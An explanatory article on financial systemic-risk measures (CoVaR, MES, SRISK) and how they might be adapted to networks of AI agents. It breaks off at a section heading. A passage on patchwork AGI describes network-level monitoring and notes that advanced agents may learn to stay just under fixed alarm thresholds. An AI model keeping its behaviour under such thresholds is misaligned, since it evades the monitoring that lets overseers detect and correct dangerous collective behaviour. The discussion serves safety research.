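# Financial systemic-risk measurement as a template for assessing AI agent networks

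## What systemic risk is and why it is applied to AI agents

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working, rather than just one of its members. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) traces the term to finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. After the 2007–09 crisis, economists and supervisors built tools to estimate this risk and assign shares of it to individual institutions. Researchers now propose similar tools for networks of AI agents. These agents are AI models that use software tools to take actions over many steps, and they exchange messages, tasks, files or payments with one another. In both settings, a supervisor can test every member, find nothing wrong, and still know little about how the members will behave together.

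### The crisis of 2008

The losses that set off the crisis were small compared with the damage that followed. In *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*, a speech he gave as chairman of the US Federal Reserve, Bernanke (2012) put the potential losses on subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Global stock markets sometimes lose more than that in a day without obvious harm. The fall in internet company shares a few years earlier wiped out more than $8 trillion of paper wealth, and only a short, mild recession followed.

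Bernanke attributes the difference to who bore the losses. Many types of investor shared the losses on internet shares. The mortgage losses fell disproportionately on heavily indebted banks, brokers and investment vehicles, which depended on short-term loans that their lenders could decline to renew. Much of this borrowing was repo, in which the borrower hands over securities as collateral and receives somewhat less than their value in cash. When lenders began to fear being left with collateral in a falling market, they lent less against it or stopped lending. The borrowers then had to sell assets quickly, which pushed prices down, weakened other holders of similar assets and gave lenders another reason to pull back. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, a money market fund that held its debt could no longer repay investors in full, and investors rushed to withdraw their money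 from other such funds as well.

Bear Stearns, another investment bank, met its supervisor's capital standard until the day it was sold. *Chairman Cox Letter to Basel Committee in Support of New Guidance* (Cox, 2008) reports that the firm's capital ratio was an estimated 13.5% at the end of February 2008, above the 10% that regulators treated as well capitalised. Its cash and easily sold assets fell from $18.1 billion on Monday 10 March to $2 billion on Thursday, and on Sunday it agreed to a takeover by JP Morgan Chase. Cox, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), concluded that the cause was a loss of confidence, not a shortage of capital. But he was not neutral, because the SEC supervised Bear Stearns, and the figures came from the firm itself. Bernanke also later wrote that stronger capital standards would have made the whole system more resilient. The case is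 therefore better evidence that a firm can look sound on the measure in use than that a sound firm can collapse in a week.

### Common exposure and contagion

Institutions can fail together in two ways. Common exposure means that many members of a system depend on the same thing, so one fault or shock hits all of them at once. In 2007, for example, many firms held securities whose value depended on American house prices. Contagion means that distress spreads from one member to another through a link, as when Lehman's failure hurt the fund that had lent to it. Forced sales have features of both, since the seller's distress spreads to other firms, but through the assets they all hold rather than through a contract.

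The dispute over which route matters more predates the crisis. In *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, an essay from the Bank for International Settlements, Borio (2003) objected to the usual picture of systemic risk, in which one firm's failure brings down others. He accepted that single failures, such as Herstatt in 1974 and Barings in the 1990s, could spread through payment systems and loans between banks. But he thought these cases were minor compared with crises in which many lenders had bet on the same boom, including those in the Nordic countries, Japan and East Asia. His evidence was mostly historical, along with one study of Austrian banks, and he did not measure how much each route contributes in general. The events of 2008 fit his view of how danger builds up, though in the runs that Bernanke describes, transmission between firms played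 a larger part in the collapse itself.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A cap on what one bank may lend another limits contagion, but it does not protect two banks that own the same bonds and have never dealt with each other.

### From single institutions to the system

Microprudential supervision looks at each financial institution on its own, while macroprudential supervision looks at the system they form. Borio rejected what he described as the strict microprudential view, that a financial system is sound if, and only if, every institution in it is sound. Some institutions can fail without much harm to the economy, so the system can be sound even when some of its members are not. Having only sound institutions may not be enough either, because prudence in one firm can harm the rest. A bank that sees risk rising will sensibly tighten its lending and sell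 assets. If all banks do so together, asset prices fall, borrowers get into trouble, and each bank may end up worse off. On Borio's account, institutions partly produce the risk they face, which the microprudential approach treats as coming from outside.

Borio also noted that this danger is hard to measure because indicators of perceived risk can be lowest near the peak of a boom, when imbalances are greatest. In a boom, asset prices are high, lenders charge little extra for risk, and banks set aside less against bad loans. He thought analysts were reasonably good at ranking institutions by risk at a given moment but poor at judging how the risk of the whole system changes over time.

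By 2008 few governments had acted on such ideas. Bernanke recalls that no public body in the United States or most other advanced economies had both the mandate and the authority to limit risks arising from the collective behaviour of financial firms. Under the microprudential method, supervisors set requirements firm by firm, and the risk of the system was whatever resulted. The reforms that followed introduced a macroprudential method, in which the supervisor first decides how large a loss the system may suffer in bad times, then sets each firm's requirement according to how much that firm adds to the total. VoxEU's *We are all macroprudentialists now* compares such a supervisor to an asset manager who cares about the loss on a whole portfolio and therefore watches which securities move together.

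### Capital, value-at-risk and expected shortfall

To set such a requirement, a supervisor needs an estimate of how much a bank could lose in bad times. Capital is the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. A bank with £10 million of capital can lose £10 million and still repay everyone it owes. Two standard measures describe how large a bank's losses might be. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest amount *x* for which the probability of losing more than *x* is no greater than a stated small probability *q*. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst share *q* of cases.

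The following invented bank faces 100 equally likely scenarios for the coming year.

| Loss (£ million) | Number of scenarios |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70 |
| 10 | 25 |
| 40 | 3 |
| 80 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 |

If *q* is 5%, the bank's value-at-risk is £10 million, because it loses more than that in exactly five scenarios. Its expected shortfall is the average loss in those five scenarios, which are three losses of £40 million, one of £80 million and one of £200 million, so it comes to £80 million. Value-at-risk marks where the worst losses begin but doesn't measure how large they get. If the worst loss were £2 billion instead of £200 million, value-at-risk would stay at £10 million while expected shortfall would rise to £440 million.

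### What a measure of systemic risk has to do

A systemic-risk measure must aggregate the members' losses into a figure for the whole system, condition on distress, and attribute the total to its sources. An example with two banks, A and B, shows why each step is needed. Suppose each bank faces the losses in the table. In one version of the system, the banks hold the same investments, so their losses are equal in every scenario. In the other, their investments are so different that whenever one bank loses money, the other loses none.

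The pair's combined risk cannot be calculated from the single-bank figures, which are the same whether the banks share investments or not. Expected shortfall, the average loss across the five worst scenarios, reflects the common exposure. It is £160 million for the pair with shared investments and £120 million with separate ones. Value-at-risk is lower with shared investments, at £20 million, than with separate ones, at £40 million, because separate troubles make moderately bad years more frequent. A supervisor relying on value-at-risk would therefore prefer the system in which both banks can lose £200 million at once. The £40 million also exceeds the sum of the two banks' own values-at-risk, so adding up single-firm figures does not even give a safe upper limit.

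Conditioning on distress means looking at the system only in states where something has already gone wrong. Bank B loses £6.5 million in an average scenario, whether or not it shares investments with bank A. In A's five worst scenarios, however, B loses £80 million on average if they share investments and nothing if they do not. The conditional figure doesn't identify the cause of B's losses. Here the £80 million arises without any direct link between the banks, but the same number could appear if A's failure had caused B's losses.

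Attribution divides the system's risk among its members, links or shared components. Borio suggested using each institution's marginal contribution. Removing B from the pair with shared investments lowers expected shortfall from £160 million to £80 million, so B contributes £80 million. Removing B from the pair with separate investments lowers it from £120 million to £80 million, so B contributes only £40 million, even though its own books are just as risky. The two banks with separate investments contribute £80 million together, which leaves £40 million of the system's £120 million unattributed, so a supervisor who wants the shares to add up to the total needs another rule. In 2003 Borio described estimating such contributions as an open research question.

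### AI agents as members of a system

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the London legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) identify three features that distinguish an AI agent from a chatbot. The user sets the goal, but the agent chooses how to pursue it. The agent can use software tools and recruit other AI systems. It also acts directly on outside systems, for instance by making a payment. Many agents run on the same few foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that developers use to build more specialised products. An agent network is a set of agents, possibly with different owners, that interact with one another.

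AI agents can also fail together through common exposure or contagion. A flaw in a foundation model or an outage at a cloud provider is a common exposure for every agent that depends on it. Contagion occurs when one agent passes a corrupted file or a manipulative message to the next. Reed and colleagues list correlated behaviour and concentrated infrastructure among the systemic risks of agentic AI, and point out that existing macroprudential instruments address human failures, not failures that emerge between agents. They overstate the contrast when they write that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional. Borio's banks each cut lending for their own good reasons, without intending to act together. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make the same shift from microprudential to macroprudential analysis for agents that share a foundation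 model.

Financial supervisors have begun to raise this concern about their own sector. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that traders' reliance on AI models could lead to herd-like behaviour (Reuters, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 2026). He singled out traders who use a small group of models with overlapping training data, and agents that move deposits faster than banks can respond (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). In the same month, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what happens when many agents react to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). These warnings concern possible mechanisms rather than observed damage. Reuters also notes that 87% of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI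 as a salient risk, but the figure is weak evidence of concern about agent networks because the worries it lists from that survey are cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a fall in their earnings.

Outside finance, the evidence is thinner. Darius and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, define emergent behaviour as system behaviour that nobody can deduce from the individual components because it arises through their interaction. They then work through hypothetical scenarios in an electricity grid and a welfare system to find risks of this kind, but they don't estimate how likely those risks are.

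### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Interaction might also make a network more capable than any of its members. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a group of more limited agents with complementary skills, which it calls patchwork AGI. People usually imagine AGI as a single system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. As a small-scale example, the paper describes four agents producing a financial report that none of them could produce alone. The first splits up the assignment, the second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts the figures, the fourth runs the analysis in code, and the first assembles the result.

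The argument rests partly on economics. A single top model is too expensive for most tasks, so firms buy cheaper specialists and software that routes work between them, while common communication standards make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. The argument also rests on individual models having uneven abilities, but the paper is dated on this point. It says most models can complete software tasks that take under three hours, whereas agents in late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single models improve, there is less reason to expect a network of agents to reach general ability before a single model does. Cost and specialisation are still reasons to expect large networks.

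A patchwork that nobody planned is the worrying case for safety. Tomašev and colleagues think that the transition could be gradual, or could come suddenly when someone introduces a better system for distributing tasks, and that it might go unrecognised for a while. In the theoretical model of *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), an operator can cross the threshold by improving only routing and communication, without changing any agent, so tests of single agents would miss it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in its design for an economy of agents, which monitors individuals and pairs but not the shape of the whole network.

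Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to monitor the network as a whole. Overseers would look for systemic risks by tracking transactions, dependencies and information flows in real time, identifying critical nodes and concentrations of computing power, and following a set of key risk indicators. They would look for emerging general intelligence by watching for sudden jumps in collective problem-solving, especially when agents are also accumulating resources and coordinating more closely. They would also search interaction records for stable, dense sub-networks that might be turning into what the paper calls an intelligence core, and track the hardest tasks that the best coalitions of agents can complete.

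The paper states these aims but gives no formula for any of them. It does not specify what makes a node critical, how dense a sub-network has to be, or how large a jump should raise an alarm. One technical difficulty is that existing methods for finding groups in networks come from the study of human social life, and people, unlike AI agents, cannot be copied, deleted and restarted. Advanced agents may also learn to stay just under any fixed threshold, so the paper recommends secret triggers that change, though these would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the monitoring works.

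### Harm and ability

The monitoring proposals cover both how much harm an agent network could do and how capable it is overall. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, one bad update could make a thousand copies of a simple filing agent delete a thousand archives on the same afternoon, with no collective intelligence involved. A network of research agents might cause no damage while solving problems that none of its members could solve alone.

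The financial tools apply most directly to harm, since they start from losses and concentrate on the worst cases. A network's ability depends on the best its members achieve when they cooperate well. The same change to a network can also lower the risk of harm while raising ability. For example, replacing identical agents with varied ones reduces the chance that a single flaw disables them all, but it also supplies the complementary skills from which a patchwork AGI would form.

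## Measuring systemic risk from market prices: CoVaR, MES and SRISK

Banks publish accounts once a quarter, but a listed bank's share price changes every trading day and reflects what investors expect for the bank. Economists have used these prices to build three widely used measures of systemic risk. CoVaR estimates how badly the financial system could do when one institution is in distress. Marginal expected shortfall (MES) is the average loss on one institution's shares when the whole market is doing badly. SRISK combines a similar estimate with the institution's debts to calculate how much capital it would lack in a severe market fall. All three need only public data, so researchers can calculate them for hundreds of firms without a supervisor's access to the books.

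### CoVaR

Adrian and Brunnermeier circulated the first version of *CoVaR* on 5 September 2008, ten days before Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and published the final version in 2016. CoVaR is the value-at-risk of the financial system on condition that a particular institution is in a given state. Write X_i for the percentage loss on bank i's shares in a week, and X_sys for the loss on the shares of all financial institutions together. The 1% CoVaR for a bank in distress is the number that satisfies

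Pr(X_sys > CoVaR | X_i = VaR_i) = 1%

where VaR_i is the bank's own 1% value-at-risk. The main measure, ΔCoVaR, is the difference that the bank's distress makes:

ΔCoVaR = CoVaR with the bank at its value-at-risk − CoVaR with the bank at its median loss

Defining distress by each bank's own value-at-risk makes distress equally likely for every bank. If distress were instead defined as a fixed loss of, say, 20%, a cautious bank could look more dangerous than a reckless one, because the cautious bank would lose that much only in a catastrophe that hit everyone.

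Adrian and Brunnermeier estimate CoVaR mainly by quantile regression. Ordinary regression fits a line through the middle of a cloud of points, while quantile regression fits a line that leaves a chosen share of the points above it. Each point here is one week, with the bank's loss on the horizontal axis and the system's loss on the vertical axis. For a 1% CoVaR, the procedure penalises a point above the line 99 times as heavily as a point the same distance below, which pushes the line up until only about 1% of the weeks lie above it. The line has the form

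system loss = a + b × bank loss

and its height at any bank loss is the CoVaR for that loss. Subtracting the height at the median from the height at the value-at-risk removes a:

ΔCoVaR = b × (bank's value-at-risk − bank's median loss)

If b is 0.1, the bank's value-at-risk is 11% and its median loss is zero, then ΔCoVaR is 1.1 percentage points. This is close to the data, where the average firm had a weekly value-at-risk of 11.1% and a ΔCoVaR of 1.2 points. The system's value-at-risk was 4.8%. The full estimates also let the line shift each week with the previous week's values of seven market indicators, such as share price volatility and the extra interest that riskier companies pay compared with the government.

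When the losses of the bank and the system follow a joint normal distribution, ΔCoVaR has a short formula. Let ρ be the correlation between the two losses, σ_i and σ_sys their volatilities (the standard deviations of their weekly losses), and z the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability 1%, about 2.33. Average losses are zero. If the bank loses x, the system's loss has a mean of ρ × σ_sys × x/σ_i and a standard deviation of σ_sys × √(1 − ρ²). At the bank's value-at-risk, x equals z × σ_i, so the mean is z × ρ × σ_sys. At its median loss, x is zero and so is the mean. The standard deviation is the same in both states and cancels out, which leaves

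ΔCoVaR = z × ρ × σ_sys

If the correlation between the bank and the system is 0.6 and the system's volatility is 2%, the system's value-at-risk is 2.33 × 2% × 0.8, or about 3.7%, when the bank is in its normal state. When the bank is in distress, it is about 6.5%. The difference is 2.33 × 0.6 × 2%, or about 2.8 percentage points.

### Marginal expected shortfall

Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, turn the condition round. A firm's MES is its average loss on the worst 5% of days for the market:

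MES_i = −E[R_i | R_m ≤ −VaR_m]

where R_i and R_m are the returns on the firm's shares and on the market, and VaR_m is the market's 5% value-at-risk. With about 250 trading days in a year, estimating it can be as simple as averaging the firm's returns over the 12 or 13 worst.

The idea comes from how banks divide their own risk among trading desks. A portfolio's loss is the weighted sum of the losses on its parts, so its expected shortfall is the weighted sum of the parts' average losses in the portfolio's worst cases. If the banking system is the portfolio and each bank is a part, the banks' shares add up to the system's expected shortfall. For the earlier pair of banks with separate investments, marginal contributions left part of the £120 million unattributed. Averaging each bank's losses over the pair's five worst scenarios, with ties split evenly, assigns £60 million to each.

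Acharya and colleagues derive the measure from a model in which a shortage of capital across the banking sector harms the rest of the economy, and no bank takes that harm into account. The regulator's best response in the model is to tax each bank, with part of the tax rising with the bank's systemic expected shortfall, the capital it would lack in a crisis that left the whole sector short. This shortfall increases with the bank's MES and its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its equity.

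Conditioning on a market crisis can rank firms differently from conditioning on a firm's own distress. Adrian and Brunnermeier give the example of a venture capital firm whose returns depend mostly on its own luck. It would probably suffer badly in a financial crisis, so a measure like MES would be high. But its distress in an ordinary week carries almost no information about the system, so its ΔCoVaR would be low. Acharya and colleagues prefer to compare firms within the same crisis. They object that CoVaR uses a different event for each firm, and that under some assumptions it treats two firms as equally systemic when they have the same correlation with the market but very different volatilities. The normal formula above has this property because it does not include the firm's volatility, σ_i.

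### SRISK

MES is a percentage fall in share price, which may or may not be enough to leave a bank short of capital. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, turn it into a sum of money. Let D be the book value of a bank's debt, W the market value of its equity, and k the share of assets that a prudent bank would hold as capital. The bank's capital shortfall today is what it should hold minus what it has:

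shortfall = k × (D + W) − W

Now suppose that a crisis reduces the value of the equity by a fraction L. Brownlees and Engle assume that the bank cannot renegotiate its debt, so D stays the same while W becomes W × (1 − L). Substituting and collecting terms gives

SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × W × (1 − L)

For a bank with debt of 900, equity with a market value of 100, and k of 8%, required capital is 8% of 1,000, or 80, so the bank has a surplus of 20. If its equity falls by 50%, it has 50 left against a requirement of 8% of 950, or 76, and is short by 26. The formula gives the same answer, 72 − 0.92 × 50 = 26. Any fall of more than about 22% would leave this bank short. With the same equity but debt of 400, it would have a surplus of 14 after a 50% fall.

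Brownlees and Engle define the crisis as a market fall of more than 10% in a month. To estimate L, they fit a model in which the volatility of the firm and the market, and the correlation between them, change daily. They then simulate many possible months from the current state, keep those in which the market falls by more than 10%, and average the firm's losses in them. They set k at 8% because well-run large banks held roughly that much in normal times. Wells Fargo averaged about 10% between 2009 and 2011, and JP Morgan about 7%.

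The system's total SRISK is the sum of all positive SRISKs, and can be interpreted as the cost to a government of recapitalising the system in a crisis. Surpluses are left out because a healthy bank's spare capital is unlikely to reach a failing one during a crisis. New York University publishes rankings of this kind online. According to Money and Banking's *Brexit and Systemic Risk*, the version in regular use assumes a much harsher crisis, a 40% fall in the global stock market over six months, and sets k at 5.5% in Europe and 8% elsewhere. The formula needs equity, debt and a share price, and an AI agent has none of these.

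### The record around 2008

Brownlees and Engle calculated SRISK monthly for 95 US financial firms, each worth more than $5 billion in mid-2007, using only the data available at each date. The table gives some of these firms' percentage shares of the system's total SRISK. A dash means the firm was not among the top ten.

| Firm | Early 2005 | Early 2007 | Early 2008 | Early 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
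| Fannie Mae | 28.2 | 17.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Freddie Mac | 21.4 | 22.1 | 8.9 | – |
| Morgan Stanley | 12.7 | 23.5 | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| Bear Stearns | 9.2 | 13.1 | 5.3 | – |
| Lehman Brothers | 6.1 | 12.6 | 8.8 | – |
| Citigroup | – | – | 16.6 | 17.5 |
| Bank of America | – | – | – | 14.1 |
| AIG | – | – | – | 8.0 |

The five firms ranked highest in 2005 all played a large part in the crisis, and by the end of September 2008 four of them had failed, been sold or come under government control. That is impressive for a formula that uses only public data. But Citigroup and the insurer AIG, which later became two of the largest contributors, looked adequately capitalised until July 2007, and AIG was still not in the top ten in early 2008, about six months before its rescue. This may be partly because SRISK excludes off-balance-sheet positions, a limitation Brownlees and Engle acknowledge.

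The total was less useful as an early warning. It stayed near $100 billion from 2005 until July 2007, quadrupled in about six months as subprime mortgage problems became apparent, and peaked at around $800 billion in September 2008.

Brownlees and Engle also tested whether SRISK predicted which firms would draw on the Federal Reserve's support programmes after March 2008. Of the 95 firms in the test, 40 did. A statistical model using industry, size, volatility and the fall in equity up to then explained 18.2% of the variation in support. Adding SRISK raised this to 21.5%, while adding systemic expected shortfall instead raised it to 21.1%. The gain is statistically significant but modest, and the predictors came from the end of March 2008, after the collapse of Bear Stearns. In a separate test on monthly data from 2003 to 2012, growth in total SRISK preceded falls in industrial production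 and rises in unemployment. At horizons of ten to twelve months, it added about 12 percentage points to the share of variation in industrial production that the model explained, but the data cover only one great financial crisis.

Acharya and colleagues tested how well MES explained three outcomes at large financial firms: the capital shortfalls US regulators found in their spring 2009 stress tests, the fall in share prices during the crisis, and the rise in the cost of insuring the firms' debt against default. MES and leverage together had significant explanatory power, while a firm's volatility and its own expected shortfall had little. This supports looking at the market's bad days and not just the firm's.

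Adrian and Brunnermeier used a much larger sample of 1,823 listed US banks, brokers, insurers and real estate companies, with weekly data from 1971 to mid-2013. Firms with a high value-at-risk did not generally have a high ΔCoVaR, so single-firm risk was a poor guide to systemic risk. But ΔCoVaR was low during the credit boom of 2003–06, when markets were calm. Borio had described the same problem with indicators of perceived risk before the crisis. A supervisor who set capital requirements by the current ΔCoVaR would be too lenient while risk was building up and too strict once a crisis began.

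Their solution is a forecast, forward-ΔCoVaR, calculated from market conditions and a firm's size, leverage, reliance on short-term funding and recent share valuation. In a boom, this forecast tends to be high when current ΔCoVaR is low. A forecast using data up to the end of 2006 explained 36.6% of the differences in ΔCoVaR among 378 bank holding companies at the end of 2008, whereas a similar forecast of value-at-risk explained 1%. The result depends on the date and method. A one-year forecast from the end of 2007 explained only 17.8%, while according to the abstract of a 2011 draft by Adrian and Brunnermeier, the 2006 forecast predicted "more than half of realized covariances". The test is also limited because the forecast predicts a later value of ΔCoVaR, not bank failures or losses to the economy.

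### Association and cause

A high ΔCoVaR means that the system tends to do badly when the bank does. Like the conditional losses in the two-bank example, it does not show whether the cause is contagion or common exposure, and the losses may even be spreading from other firms to the bank. When returns are jointly normal, the bank enters the formula only through its correlation with the system, which is the same in both directions. Conditioning on the system's distress instead of the bank's gives z × ρ × σ_i, so the two figures differ only because the bank and the system have different volatilities.

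Adrian and Brunnermeier say that ΔCoVaR captures both spillovers and common exposure, and that causal claims need a specific model. They give the example of two groups of institutions that each pass half of any loss on to the other. If a shock makes the first group lose 10%, the second loses 5%, the first then loses another 2.5%, and so on, until the first has lost 13.3% and the second 6.7%. A recession could cause the same losses in two unconnected groups by hitting one harder than the other, so someone who sees only the final losses cannot tell which happened.

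The same ambiguity appears when a large bank splits into ten identical smaller ones. Each has the same percentage losses as the original, and therefore the same ΔCoVaR. Adrian and Brunnermeier regard this as an advantage, because many small firms with the same investments can be as dangerous together as one large firm. As a result, though, a small bank can have a high ΔCoVaR even when saving it would make almost no difference to the system. Their dollar version multiplies ΔCoVaR by the bank's market value, which accounts for size but still does not identify a cause.

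SRISK has the same limitation, and Brownlees and Engle make no assumption about whether undercapitalised banks cause a market fall or result from it. Association may be enough for a warning system, but a supervisor deciding whether more capital in one bank would protect the others needs to know how losses spread between banks. Contagion models are meant to show this.

### How much the measures add to simpler ones

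Critics have asked whether these measures add much to what analysts already know from a firm's size, leverage or market beta, which is the average percentage change in its share price when the market moves by 1%. If returns are normally distributed, ΔCoVaR and MES add very little. At any given date, z and system volatility are the same for every bank, so ranking banks by ΔCoVaR is the same as ranking them by correlation with the system. MES equals beta multiplied by the market's expected shortfall, so ranking by MES is the same as ranking by beta. SRISK then combines beta, debt and equity.

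Real losses are not normally distributed, but modelling them more realistically seems to matter mainly under stress. Brownlees and Engle compared their SRISK rankings, which use a model of changing volatility, with those from a simple version that assumes normal returns and a constant beta. The rank correlation was between 0.97 and 0.99 in early 2005, 2006 and 2007, so the two versions ordered firms almost identically in calm years. It fell to between 0.74 and 0.79 in 2008, 2009 and 2010. Acharya and colleagues likewise report that beta explained less than their own measures did in the crisis.

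No single characteristic reproduces the SRISK ranking. Its rank correlation with leverage was about 0.3 before the crisis and close to zero in early 2009, and its correlations with assets and market value were generally lower. The ranking therefore depends on how SRISK combines familiar quantities. Its main benefit is an explicit rule for weighing a bank's debt against its equity and its sensitivity to the market, rather than new information.

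### Estimation error

Estimates of extreme losses rest on few observations. The full ΔCoVaR sample covers 2,209 weeks, so the worst 1% is 22 weeks. Firms could enter the sample with only 260 weeks of data, of which the worst 1% is two or three. Adrian and Brunnermeier tested whether each firm's losses exceeded its estimated value-at-risk about as often as they should, given what had happened before. At the 1% level, the quantile regression estimates passed for 46% of firms, and estimates from an alternative model of changing volatility passed for 20%. At the 5% level, the shares were 52% and 70%. These tests cover only the value-at-risk of individual firms, which is one input to ΔCoVaR. The relation between a firm and the system in the same few weeks is even harder to estimate.

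Adrian and Brunnermeier accept that such measures are imprecise, which is one reason they tie ΔCoVaR to characteristics that are easier to observe, such as size and leverage. They also re-estimated ΔCoVaR for two firms with share prices going back to 1926. The new estimates had a 96% correlation with those from the shorter period but implied slightly higher risk. In *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2016) went further and concluded that estimation error alone prevents regulators from reliably identifying the most dangerous banks.

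Brownlees and Engle publish a range around each SRISK share. In early 2010, Bank of America's share was 10.7%, with a range from 6.1% to 15.2%. These ranges understate the total uncertainty because the simulations treat the model's estimated parameters as known. The ranking can also depend on the size of the assumed market fall. Replacing the 10% fall with a 20% fall left the ranking almost unchanged in 2005 and 2006, but the rank correlation between the two versions was only about 0.6 in 2008 and 2009. Most of the movement was among firms low in the ranking. SRISK may thus be good enough for choosing a group of firms to examine more closely, but small differences in rank mean little.

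### Perverse incentives

A bank penalized for a high ΔCoVaR could lower it by taking more risk unrelated to the system, even though this would make the bank more likely to fail. The bank in the earlier example has a volatility of 4% and a correlation of 0.6 with the system. This is consistent with losses that have two parts, one that moves with the system and has a volatility of 2.4%, and one that is the bank's own and has a volatility of 3.2%. If the bank doubles the volatility of the second part to 6.4%, its total volatility rises to 6.8% and its 1% value-at-risk rises from 9.3% to 15.9%. But its correlation with the system falls to 0.35, because more of its losses are now unrelated to everyone else's, and its ΔCoVaR drops from 2.8 to 1.6 percentage points.

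*Pitfalls in the Use of Systemic Risk Measures* (Löffler and Raupach, 2018) describes a range of cases in which a change at a bank raises systemic risk but lowers the bank's measured contribution to it. In the example here, the gamble would not change the bank's MES, because its beta is unchanged. SRISK counts only debt on the balance sheet, so a bank could improve its score by moving borrowing off the balance sheet.

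Share prices also reflect the government help that investors expect. Adrian and Brunnermeier found a much higher ΔCoVaR for Goldman Sachs and Lehman Brothers than for Bank of America and JP Morgan during 2007–08. They link the difference to Goldman's lack of access to public support until October 2008. A bank that investors expect the government to rescue can therefore look safer than its business justifies.

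The inventors of these measures disagree about how to use them. Adrian and Brunnermeier advise against using ΔCoVaR as a regulatory target or the basis for a tax. Acharya and colleagues propose a tax on systemic expected shortfall, and argue that their measure suits this because it comes from an economic model and is additive when firms merge or split. These properties answer the objection about attribution, but estimating each firm's tax from a handful of bad days remains a problem.

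### Later versions

The original definition of CoVaR conditions on a bank's loss being exactly equal to its value-at-risk, which leaves out anything worse. *Measuring risk contagion in financial networks with CoVaR* (Das and Fasen-Hartmann, 2025) explains that many later studies condition on losses beyond the value-at-risk instead, which behaves better in models of dependence. The paper applies this version to a network of banks connected through the assets they hold, and adds an index of how strongly extreme losses at one firm go with extreme losses at another. The index is meant for cases in which joint extremes become rare as losses grow, even though the firms move together in ordinary times. The normal model is one such case, which is a reason for caution about using correlations from calm markets to judge a crash.

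CoVaR also considers one distressed institution at a time, although crises often involve several. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On multivariate contribution measures of systemic risk with applications in cryptocurrency market*, study measures that condition on distress at a whole group. They express the result as a ratio to the risk in ordinary conditions to compare assets with very different levels of risk. They apply the method to cryptocurrencies.

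Economists at the Federal Reserve (2020) found that SRISK is generally too low because it lets surpluses in some crisis scenarios offset shortfalls in others. Suppose a bank would have a shortfall of 26 in half of all crises and a surplus of 30 in the other half. The average is a surplus of 2, so the bank adds nothing to the system's total, although its average shortfall would be 13 if surpluses counted as zero. The economists propose SRISKv2, which defines shortfall differently. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, instead measure the shortfall in the worst scenario during a market decline.

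Iyengar, Luo and colleagues (2017) object that SRISK relies on share prices with little check against a firm's financial statements. They propose an alternative that starts from those statements, and try it on JP Morgan and two insurers, Prudential and Chubb, with AIG's shortfall in 2008 as a test. This would reduce the influence of investor sentiment, but would lose the daily updating that made share prices attractive.

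### Tests on other crises

Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt made the most direct challenge to the use of these measures as warnings. According to Brownlees and Engle, their comparison of 19 systemic-risk measures used US data from 1946 to 2011 and found that many did not predict severe economic downturns. Brownlees and Engle reply that the period contains only three financial crises, so a weak average result is not surprising. They add that the comparison included a one-day version of MES but not SRISK, and that an early draft had mislabelled this version of MES as SRISK. The correction is important, but the point about rare crises applies equally to Brownlees and Engle's own evidence from 2003 to 2012.

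Longer histories help to address this. *Back to the Future* (Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues, 2016) tested CoVaR and SRISK on share prices and balance sheets from New York banks before 1933, a period of repeated panics and bank runs. The measures helped to identify systemically important banks up to six months before a panic, even after allowing for standard risk measures and bank ratios. Increases in their totals across banks also came before financial conditions worsened. This is stronger evidence than another success on data from 2008, because the measures were designed long after these panics.

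*Systemic Risk Measures* (Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret, 2025) extended the test to US stress episodes from 1895 to 2023, including the panic of 1907 and the bank failures of 2023. It dated the episodes from historical accounts and jumps in the interest rates on corporate bonds. Measures taken before an episode began predicted share returns and volatility, lending, profitability, the risk of runs and bank failures. The measures were better at ranking institutions within an episode than at predicting how bad the episode would be overall, and they were more informative when the stress was severe. Those that include leverage worked especially well for banks. The paper also found that market prices added information to the balance sheet figures supervisors already use.

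Both historical studies have co-authors who invented one of the measures tested, so independent replication would be valuable. Their finding on rankings still fits the evidence from the 2008 crisis. SRISK ranked several of the most dangerous firms near the top years in advance, but total SRISK barely changed until the crisis had begun.

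## Measuring correlated failure among AI agents

AI agents have no share prices, so applying a measure like CoVaR to them requires other data. The closest substitute is a record of how each agent performed on many tasks. The record can list errors, such as wrong answers or forecasts; harmful actions, such as deleting a file or misdirecting a payment; or only whether the whole task succeeded. Two agents' failures are correlated if they fail on the same tasks more often than they would if they failed independently at the same rates.

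*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for certification by groups of AI validators, scores a validator 1 on each case it judges wrongly and 0 on each case it judges correctly. It uses the correlation between two validators' scores in place of the correlation between share returns. The scores can come from past logs, cases with known answers or deliberate tests. Without better evidence, the proposal treats the correlation between validators from the same model family as high, up to the maximum of 1.

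Unlike share prices, task records reflect only past failures and mostly belong to the companies that run the agents. Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. But an operator can run thousands of extra test episodes, while a bank supervisor has to wait for the next crisis.

### A conditional failure rate

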